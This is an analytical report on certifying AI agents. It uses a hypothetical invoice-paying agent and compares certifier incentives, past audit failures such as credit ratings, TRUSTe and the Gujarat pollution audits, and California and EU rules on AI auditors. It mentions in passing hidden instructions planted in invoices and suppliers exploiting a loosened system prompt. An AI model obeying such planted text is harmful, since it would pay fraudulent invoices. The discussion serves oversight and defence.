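For the invoice agent, the payment service could send the certifier a nightly report with the model versions, the text of the instructions and the approval threshold. If a customer raised the threshold from $2,000 to $9,000, a public register could show the next morning that claim 2 had lapsed for that customer. Claim 1 would still hold, because the threshold doesn't affect how invoices are matched to orders.

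It is hard to decide which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change to an AI system should trigger recertification, and they warn auditors against overreacting. If correcting a typo in the instructions suspends a certificate, customers will soon ignore suspension notices. Monitoring also covers only what software can measure. A nightly report would show that approvers clicked the button, but not whether they understood the invoice.

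### Four changes to the invoice agent

The three approaches can give different results for the same change. The "system prompt" in the table is the company's standing instructions to the agent's model.

| Change | Plan approved in advance | EU test, if it applied | Automatic lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version: the laboratory's successor replaces the agent's model | Allowed if the plan covers it and the new pair of models passes | Probably substantial if error rates change and the assessment did not foresee the switch | Claims 3 and 4 lapse; claims 1 and 2 stand |
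| New tool: the agent can e-mail suppliers | Outside the plan, unless the company described the tool and its tests in advance | Probably substantial, because the agent could now leak one supplier's prices to another | Claim 4 lapses, because the specialists had no e-mail tool to exploit; the certifier also has to review the new risk of leaks |
| New system prompt: the agent should not hold up invoices over small differences in the amount | Allowed if the plan covers new wording and the agent passes again | Depends on how much the agent's behavior changes | Claims 3 and 4 lapse until a retest, because the certificate names version 14 |
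| New kind of user: suppliers can log in and give the agent instructions | Outside the plan, because the intended use has changed | Probably substantial, because both the purpose and the risks have changed | Claims 3 and 4 lapse, because the certificate covers only trained finance staff |

The new system prompt is the change the company would most easily dismiss as routine, because it is one sentence and solves a real problem for customers whose payments are late. But a supplier who learned of it could add $40 to every invoice, and the payment code might not stop this if it allows for shipping and taxes. If the certificate lapsed automatically, somebody would at least have to test the new sentence.

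A new kind of user is the hardest change to detect. A customer could introduce one by giving a supplier's employee a login. No version number would change, so the nightly report would miss the change unless it also listed users.

### Frequent reviews or broader certificates

Strict rules for changes cost money. By the earlier estimate, repeating the model tests and the decision for the invoice agent takes 2.5 person-months, or $75,000. If the company replaced the agent's model every four months, it would pay $225,000 a year, almost as much as the $240,000 original review.

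Reviews also cause delay, which can make customers less safe. A laboratory's new model may resist hidden instructions better than the old one, but the company keeps using the old one during the review. If the laboratory withdraws the old model at short notice, the company may have to switch before the certifier has finished.

A broad certificate avoids both problems. The certifier could attest only that the payment service limits losses whichever model the company uses. That statement would be useful and would stay valid when the company changed models, but the buyer would not learn how often the agent pays false invoices below the limits. An even broader statement, that the company "tests its models responsibly", would almost never lapse because it guarantees so little.

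It is better to let the claims in one certificate expire separately. Claims 1 and 2 concern code that changes rarely, so they can last the full 12 months. Claim 3 should lapse with each new model, but the company could renew it cheaply under an approved plan. If a program ran the 3,000 tests and the certifier spent half a person-month preparing new invoices and checking the results, each renewal would cost about $15,000, so three renewals a year would cost about $45,000.

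Claim 4 is harder to renew because it depends on skilled people attacking the system, and the company may pay for that only once a year. After a change of model in May, the register would then show claims 1 and 2 in force, claim 3 renewed and claim 4 lapsed. A customer who receives invoices from thousands of unfamiliar suppliers might wait for the specialists to test the system again before installing the update, while one with a dozen long-standing suppliers might go ahead.

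## Who pays the certifier

The company that sells the invoice agent pays for the first review and for every renewal. A certifier that refuses the certificate may lose all this income to a more lenient rival. It gains by passing a product it should have refused whenever

F > p × L

Here F is the fees the certifier keeps by passing the product, p is the chance that someone discovers the mistake, and L is what the certifier then loses in customers, fines and damages.

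Suppose the company would pay $60,000 a year for five years of renewals, so F is $300,000, and the certifier would lose $4 million if the bad product were discovered. If the chance of discovery is 5 percent, the certifier's expected loss is $200,000, so it makes more money by passing the product. Refusing is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above 7.5 percent. If two other clients paying the same fees would also leave a certifier known for strictness, F rises to $900,000, and the chance of discovery would have to be above 22.5 percent.

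With AI, both p and L may be low. When an agent pays a false invoice, it can be hard to tell whether the certifier overlooked a fault or the thief invented a new trick. A certifier also can't lose more than it is worth, so L is at most $2 million for a startup worth $2 million, however much harm its certificate does.

Auditors may favor a client without consciously deciding to. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

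A certifier can lose access to a company as well as its fees. Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". METR had a similar worry, even though OpenAI did not pay it for its August investigation.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until the early 1970s they earned their money mainly by selling ratings to investors. They then began to charge the companies and banks that issue the bonds.

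Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate each bundle. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the highest grade, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused to give undeserved grades would have lost its share of a booming market, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten its survival.

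Such a delay weakens the deterrent a lot. If the certifier in the example discounts future losses by 10 percent a year, losing $4 million ten years from now is like losing about $1.5 million today. Its expected loss falls from $200,000 to about $77,000.

Duflo and colleagues mention two studies that support this account. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of loans or bonds. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that worked with paying customers, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

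Some bad ratings were honest mistakes. The agencies' models underestimated how many homeowners would default at the same time, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same error. But an agency under less pressure to approve the bundles would have had more reason to look for it.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge bond issuers up front. An agency could then keep its fee for a review even if the issuer disliked the result. But the issuer could still take its next bond elsewhere, so the agreement didn't protect the agency's future fees from that issuer, which were worth more than the fee for one review.

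### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe certified the privacy practices of websites, which paid it up to $7,999 a year and displayed its seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the seal helped visitors find trustworthy sites. He used safety ratings of about half a million of the most popular sites from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's programs signed up to each site with a separate e-mail address and counted the junk mail that followed. They also installed the software that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

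| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, a competitor | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

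A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17 percent of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38 percent of the untrustworthy ones. He attributes this to adverse selection, in which the least deserving applicants are the most eager to apply. A dubious site has more to gain from a seal than a famous one, and TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a site to change anything.

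TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. The study's findings and TRUSTe's reply can both be true, because TRUSTe's rules did not restrict spyware or the amount of e-mail a site could send. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that users treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. Part of the problem was therefore the seal's narrow scope, as with the Windows certificate, and different funding would not have fixed that.

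BBBOnLine also took fees from the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, but it evaluated applicants in more detail. Its better result is based on only three untrustworthy sites and is not statistically significant, but it suggests that a certifier paid by applicants can be reasonably strict. BBBOnLine's strictness did not bring it commercial success. It had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 privacy seals, and later closed the program to new applicants.

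In 2014 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013, while its website promised that every certified company received one. It also alleged that TRUSTe let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000. That was less than $200 for each review it allegedly missed, and probably less than the reviews would have cost. In March 2015 the FTC approved a final order that prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process (FTC 2015).

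### The Boeing 737 MAX

An examiner can also depend on a company for a salary. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, authorizes some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that Boeing's designs meet FAA rules. The agency gets help from people who know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays their salaries.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the people reviewing the design for the FAA handled MCAS. In 2013 one of them agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification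 requirements and more pilot training. In 2016 one raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data but did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing did not change the design adequately.

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, at the height of the aircraft's certification. Thirty-nine percent of respondents believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 percent of that group had experienced it more than once. Some blamed their dual role as Boeing's experts and the FAA's representatives. Boeing's chief executive later stressed that 97 percent understood how to report undue pressure, but the survey suggests that a reporting procedure did not prevent it.

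The survey recorded employees' perceptions and does not show that pressure caused either crash. Boeing had also wrongly assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds. Still, these employees were in a position to report the danger to the FAA, which never received the information. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) noted in July that the FAA had opened two investigations into possible violations in the program.

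Government examiners were not fully independent either. The committee's staff found cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts in Boeing's favor. In a draft survey of FAA safety employees, 49 percent of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43 percent thought it delegated too much certification work to industry. Replacing private certifiers with a government agency would therefore not be enough to protect AI examiners from pressure.

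An AI certifier that relies on a developer's own staff to run the tests has a similar problem. It should be able to speak to those staff without their managers present, and it should repeat some of the tests itself.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to pay examiners comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, its highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution in the air and wastewater.

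The system already had safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

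Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly selected 233 for the new rules. The other 240 kept the old ones. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
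- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

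To compare the two systems, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups.

Under the old rules, 29 percent of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower ones would have looked less believable. Under the new rules, auditors were 23 percentage points, or 80 percent, less likely to make such a false report.

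Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than a better group of auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Those plants had the most to fear from accurate reports, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

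The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together and added accuracy pay for all the assigned auditors a year later. Duflo and colleagues offer separate, nonexperimental evidence that accuracy pay helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. Without assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. If the fee were too low to cover the measurements, even an assigned auditor would be tempted to make them up.

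According to the pollution study, its results may not apply to other sectors or countries. A second technician can repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment, but many claims about AI have no such check. For the invoice agent, the error rate is the closest equivalent. If one certifier reports that the agent missed two of 3,000 false invoices, and a second reports ten misses in another 3,000 of the same types, luck alone would produce a split this uneven only about 4 percent of the time, so the body running the scheme would have good reason to investigate. A second examiner can't measure a model's aims in this way, so for that part of a review, the scheme could base some of the certifier's pay on how many planted faults it finds in test models.

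Certification also needs someone to act on bad results. Plants in Gujarat faced fines and closure. If customers keep buying an invoice agent after it loses its certificate, honest reports will do little to improve it.

### Payment by insurers

Underwriters Laboratories, the predecessor of UL Solutions, began with funding from insurers, who would lose money if its tests were too lenient. Insurers had sent William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago because they feared that the new electric lights would cause fires. With insurers' backing, he opened a small testing laboratory in the city the following year.

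Fire insurers paid when bad wiring burned down an insured building, so the insurers backing the laboratory would bear part of the loss if it approved dangerous wire. They also had little reason to want needlessly strict tests, which would have made them turn away customers whose buildings were safe. In the inequality, an insurer that pays for the tests has no renewal fee to lose and will probably pay for some of the harm itself.

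The laboratory later came to depend on fees from manufacturers, as UL Solutions does today. The company's AI certification therefore lacks the funding that made the original laboratory a good model. Insurers and building inspectors still gave the UL mark much of its value by asking for approved products.

AIUC comes closest to reviving the arrangement, because it combines insurance for AI agents with its AIUC-1 certificate, but the applicant pays for the audit. The insurance also gives AIUC less reason to be strict if AIUC arranges the policies and another insurer pays the claims. AIUC could then gain from approving more customers while the other company takes most of the risk.

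Some large insurers also do their own examinations of AI systems. Munich Re, a German insurer and reinsurer, has sold cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018. Other insurers would rather avoid the risk, and since January 2026 standard policy wording in the United States has let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover.

AI insurers also know much less about their risks than fire insurers came to know. Many fires happened every year, so insurers could learn which kinds of wiring caused them. AI claims are still few, and last year's may involve models that nobody uses any more. Losses can also arrive all at once. If a new attack that uses hidden text works on a popular model, hundreds of insured customers could claim in the same month.

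Insurance also works less well for frontier AI, because an insurer whose payout is capped at $5 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident does $50 million or $50 billion of harm. AI insurers may become a good source of funding for certifying agents that handle refunds or invoices, but they fund such certification only on a small scale today.

### Competing private verifiers

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some type of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of overseeing AI, and one that failed to achieve the outcomes could lose its license.

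Fathom, a nonprofit led by Freedman, proposes a voluntary version. The government would license independent verification organizations, and a developer certified by one would get some protection from liability. Freedman argues this would keep technical facts separate from political choices. According to Jefferson Public Radio, California's governor signed a law in September 2026 that sets standards for such organizations.

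Scholl, who studied the economics of AI for his doctorate, objected in 2026 that developers would choose whichever verifier was fastest and cheapest. Verifiers would then enforce only the government's minimum requirements, because stricter standards would drive clients away. He sees the rating agencies as a warning, since the government had certified them too. He considers Fathom's version weaker than Hadfield and Clark's, whose private regulators could impose meaningful penalties. A verifier that can only refuse or withdraw a certificate loses a client whenever it punishes one.

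Customers might not correct this. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire rules because a fire could destroy the building and the buyer's property inside. Scholl expects some AI buyers would prefer a lenient verifier, since much of the harm from a dangerous system would fall on other people.

One reply is that fast, cheap verification is fine if the minimum standard is good enough. BBBOnLine was more careful than TRUSTe, but it was too slow to certify many sites. If the government requires an agent to miss fewer than 1 in 500 false invoices, the public gains from a verifier that can establish this in a week instead of four months. The reply is weaker where nobody can write a measurable standard, as with a model's aims. O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology also told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations are more likely to do only the minimum when an assessment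 exists just to meet a legal requirement.

The threat of losing its license is a stronger deterrent for a verifier, because it raises L. Suppose a verifier has 40 clients, each worth $300,000 in future fees. Losing its license would cost it $12 million. Even with a 5 percent chance of discovery, its expected loss would be $600,000, twice what it gains by keeping one bad client.

But the government has to notice the failure and be willing to act. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. He writes that FTX's accountants paid a fine of just $745,000 after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. With only a handful of competent AI verifiers, a government would have the same reason to hold back.

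Careless verifiers are also hard to notice when accidents are rare. Suppose the government accepts one serious accident a year per 1,000 certified products, and a careless verifier passes products that cause one per 100. If it certifies 40 products, it has a 67 percent chance (0.99⁴⁰) of getting through a year without a serious accident, although its products are ten times as dangerous as the government allows. Judging verifiers by outcomes can work for common harms such as mistaken payments, but for rare disasters the government has to re-check the verifiers' reviews.

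Assigning verifiers at random, as in Gujarat, would keep developers from shopping around. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. Verifiers would indeed no longer compete for developers, but they could still compete for assignments if the assigning body gave more work to those whose findings held up when others repeated their tests. A verifier that invented a better test would then gain business by finding more faults. The Gujarat experiment similarly tied pay to whether findings held up.

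### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main remedies changes a different part of the certifier's incentives.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | A client cannot replace a strict certifier with a lenient one | Worked in Gujarat with the other measures | The scheme needs several competent certifiers and an honest body to assign them |
| Pooled fees | The client no longer decides what the certifier earns | Worked in Gujarat with the other measures | If payment is voluntary, a large developer can threaten to stop |
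| Cooling-off periods | Examiners cannot go straight to a job with a company they certified | US law requires a one-year wait for some moves from financial auditors to their clients | The certifier still wants the renewal fees |
| Ban on consulting for certified clients | The certifier cannot earn more from advice than from the review | US law restricts it for financial auditors | The certifier still wants the renewal fees |

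The case for banning certifiers from consulting for the companies they certify is clearest when they earn more from the advice than from the audit. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its accountants, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts. A ban would make Accenture choose between its embedded evaluators at Anthropic and its joint business group with the company.

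Banning certifiers from fixing the faults they find would make repairs harder for smaller developers, since the people who find a fault often know best how to fix it. The developer would have to make the repair itself or pay another firm to do it.

Cooling-off periods are harder to recommend for AI at present because few people can assess a frontier model, and many of them move between AI companies, government institutes and evaluators. A two-year ban on joining a certified company could make some of them refuse to work as examiners. A shorter ban that applied only to the person leading a review would address the most serious conflict of interest and deter fewer examiners.

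A related idea is to limit how long a certifier may serve one client. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported such a rule for company auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat had a three-year limit, but its audits were still unreliable. A plant that had to change auditors could look for another lenient one.

Pooled fees have some support in the AI industry. Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A fund with three or four large contributors would still depend on each of them, so a legally required levy would protect evaluators better than voluntary payments. Someone independent of the developers also has to decide who gets the money, or developers will influence the fund as they would have influenced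 a certifier they paid directly.

Assignment works best where there are many similar products and several firms able to review them. That could soon be true of agents for tasks such as processing invoices and refunds, but it isn't true of frontier models. If only three groups can review a frontier model, and one is still busy with the previous model, the random choice is between only two. Reviews of frontier models would have to rely more on pooled payment and re-checks.

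Re-checks are useful under any of these arrangements. Suppose the organization that runs a certification scheme repeats the model tests for one product in five, and a repeat exposes a wrongly passed product 80 percent of the time. In the first example, the chance of discovery rises from 5 percent to about 20 percent, and the certifier's expected loss rises from $200,000 to about $808,000. That is well above the $300,000 it would keep by passing the invoice agent, but still below the $900,000 it would lose by being strict if two other clients also left. The scheme would therefore also need to assign certifiers, so that they don't lose clients by being strict.

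Testing the invoice agent's models takes two person-months, or $60,000, so repeating the tests for one product in five would add an average of $12,000, or 5%, to each $240,000 review. The company could pay the scheme both the $240,000 and the $12,000 before it knew which certifier it would get.

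## Who oversees certifiers, and who is liable for a wrong certificate

If a scheme assigns certifiers to developers, someone must first decide which certifiers are competent. In most industries, accreditation bodies examine certifiers and make that decision. Courts provide another check, because they may order a careless certifier to compensate the people it misled.

### How accreditors examine certifiers

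The certifier of the invoice agent would seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. The standard bars certifiers from designing or selling the products they certify and from advising clients about them. A certifier must look for threats to its impartiality, including those from its sources of income, and show how it deals with them. It also needs a procedure for complaints and appeals, and insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities.

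A different standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, applies to bodies that certify management systems, such as those that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, such as what auditors must know about the technology and how much time an audit needs.

An accreditor reads the certifier's procedures and a sample of its files, interviews its staff and sends assessors to watch an audit of a real client. It returns regularly and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation. Each EU country has a single nonprofit accreditation body, so a certifier that fails there can't simply go to a more lenient one. In the United States, certifiers can choose among several private accreditors. Accreditors in different countries also evaluate one another.

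Accreditation covers only the activities it names. A firm accredited to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates has shown that it can audit a company's policies and practice, but not that it can find hidden instructions in an invoice. A buyer should therefore check whether the certifier is accredited and what the accreditation covers.

An accreditor also can't make up for certifiers' lack of a reliable method. If a scheme asked certifiers to attest that a model has no harmful aims, an assessor could confirm that the auditors had followed every step, even though those steps can't establish whether the model has such aims. And auditors will probably be more careful when they know an assessor is watching, so the accreditor would learn more from unannounced re-checks like those in Gujarat.

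### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that regulate AI auditors, although the state doesn't yet require anyone to hire them. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (Mondaq, 2026), a law firm's analysis, describes two tiers. AB 1405 requires auditors to register, and SB 813 lets the state designate those with demonstrated expertise as independent verification organizations (IVOs).

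From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit is covered if it assesses controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law. A certificate stating that the invoice agent cannot pay more than $10,000 would probably not be covered, so the certifier could sell it without registering, unless some California law required such a limit.

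To register, an auditor submits a description of its services, any accreditations it holds, the standards it applies and its reasons for claiming its methods are reliable. The agency publishes this information and issues a number that the auditor must show in its advertising. The law doesn't require the agency to test the auditor's competence first, so the number is more like a business registration than an accreditation. The agency's website must state that registration is not an endorsement, but a buyer may see only the number in the advertisement.

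A registered auditor's report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access or evidence. Auditors must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years and may not retaliate against employees who report misconduct to the state. The report goes to the developer, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

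Auditors may not evaluate their own work, or take on an audit if a financial interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The audit fee does not count as such an interest by itself. An auditor can't assign anyone who held a responsible job at the developer, in the area under audit, in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law only forbids them to seek or accept a job there while they are taking part in the audit.

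The law leaves one conflict of interest unresolved. Where appropriate, the auditor's report must describe measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. If the developer follows this advice and hires the same auditor the next year, the auditor may be judging its own solution. The law forbids this when the auditor "materially designed" the control, but it does not specify how detailed a recommendation has to be to count as design.

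Under AB 1405, an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. The agency can also refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 sets no fines. Its sanctions apply to registered auditors, so the state would have to use other laws against a firm that never registered. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own professional standards. The state's accountancy board, not the agency, investigates complaints against them.

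Running the registry may be expensive. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of the earlier version of the bill, reported an agency estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which large accounting firms could afford more easily than small specialist groups. The enacted law caps fees at the program's reasonable cost but doesn't require them to cover all of it.

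### What became of the commission and the legal defense

SB 813 began as a plan to shield certified developers from lawsuits. By the summer of 2026, before it passed, it had become a plan for a state commission. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June version, describes a seven-member body that includes the attorney general, a worker representative, and people from AI companies, academia and civil society. The commission would have published two standards for each type of AI system, a minimum for complying with the law and an advanced one for systems that go well beyond it. IVOs would have applied the advanced standard.

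The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. That was a fair point about who writes technical standards, though someone still has to choose among the standards that experts propose. The enacted law requires the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It has no commission or two-tier standard.

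The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to set criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free of the developer's control. An IVO may accept payment from the developer at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. This rule bars a developer from paying for a favorable result, but an IVO that refuses certification can still lose the developer's future business.

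The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as misrepresentation, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. IVOs must report annually on their methods and on funding changes that could affect their independence. They may redact trade secrets but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

The legal shield has been reduced to one sentence, which says that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A court may therefore consider the audit and still find the developer liable. The sentence doesn't require the system to have passed the audit, so an injured customer could presumably also cite an audit with bad results. It also doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO.

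SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Nobody has to hire an IVO to sell an AI system in California. Nine days after signing the laws, the governor ordered the agency to work faster. It now has to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029, because the statute sets that date.

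### The November recommendations

The governor also asked for advice on stricter rules, and received it in November in the Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Four experts advised the agency, including Gillian Hadfield, co-author of the proposal for licensed private regulators. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the report's advice as mandatory state standards and independent testing throughout the training, development and deployment of powerful models. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

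A California proposal would give IVOs a much larger role than SB 813 does. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) reports that licensed organizations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Requiring unredacted findings would solve a problem with the reviews at OpenAI in the summer, when the company could decide what outsiders learned about its weaknesses.

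The state could revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence or lacked expertise. It would also consider assigning evaluations itself, so that developers would no longer choose their auditors (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, and state assignment would relieve some of it.

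The report recommends funding a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. Where audits remain voluntary, this has the drawback of making them more expensive. If audits become mandatory, the surcharge works more like a small tax on frontier developers.

None of this is law. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on incident reporting and shutdown powers. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin calls the plan much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose. He thinks a court challenge is a bigger risk to it than Congress overriding state law. The recommendations deal only with catastrophic risk, so they would probably not cover the invoice agent even if the legislature adopted all of them.

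### Certificates under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already provides for an outside body, called a notified body, to examine an AI system's design and issue a certificate. Under Annex VII, the notified body first assesses the provider's quality management system, then the AI system's technical documentation, which covers design, data, testing and human oversight.

Few systems need a notified body's assessment under Annex VII. For most high-risk uses the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants or judging creditworthiness, the provider assesses its own system. Only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces or infer their emotions, can require Annex VII. But the provider may still assess its own system if it has fully applied official European standards that cover the requirements. If those standards don't exist or the provider applied only part of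 them, it has to go to a notified body. When the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority acts as the notified body. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing approval procedure for those products.

Under the law, the examiners start with documents and can get more access as they need it. They can have full access to the training and testing data, remotely if appropriate. They can demand more evidence or further tests, and must run tests themselves if they are not satisfied with the provider's. They can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters, called white-box access in AI audits, only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient.

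If the system passes, it receives a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which is valid for up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for AI in regulated products. The provider can apply to renew it after a reassessment. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. The notified body must assess later changes that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

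Each member state assesses and designates its own notified bodies, usually with the help of the national accreditation body. The European Commission and other member states then have two weeks to object if the candidate has an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relies on other evidence. Member states need to make these designations well before the duties for biometric systems take effect in December 2027. BSI was still waiting for its designation in October 2026.

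Stricter EU rules for medical devices began to apply in 2021, but the notified bodies could not reassess all the existing devices in time. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadline for many devices to 2027 or 2028. If something similar happens with biometric AI, providers will have to either wait or ask for another postponement.

### Which audits other governments require

Some legislators want to require audits sooner than California does. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls, and gets all materials reasonably necessary for the job. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, counted Illinois among the states whose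 frameworks were inspired by California's earlier frontier AI law.

The committee's analysis also covers the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress published in June 2026. Under the draft, a federal center would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The White House accord, which six companies signed in September, relies on voluntary commitments.

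Britain has concentrated on the people who do assurance work. The government proposed, in its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, to begin with a code of ethics and a description of the skills that assurance providers need, which could later support professional certification or registration. It considered it too early to accredit assurance firms because there are few settled standards to accredit them against.

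| Rule or plan | Outside review | Who approves the reviewer | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
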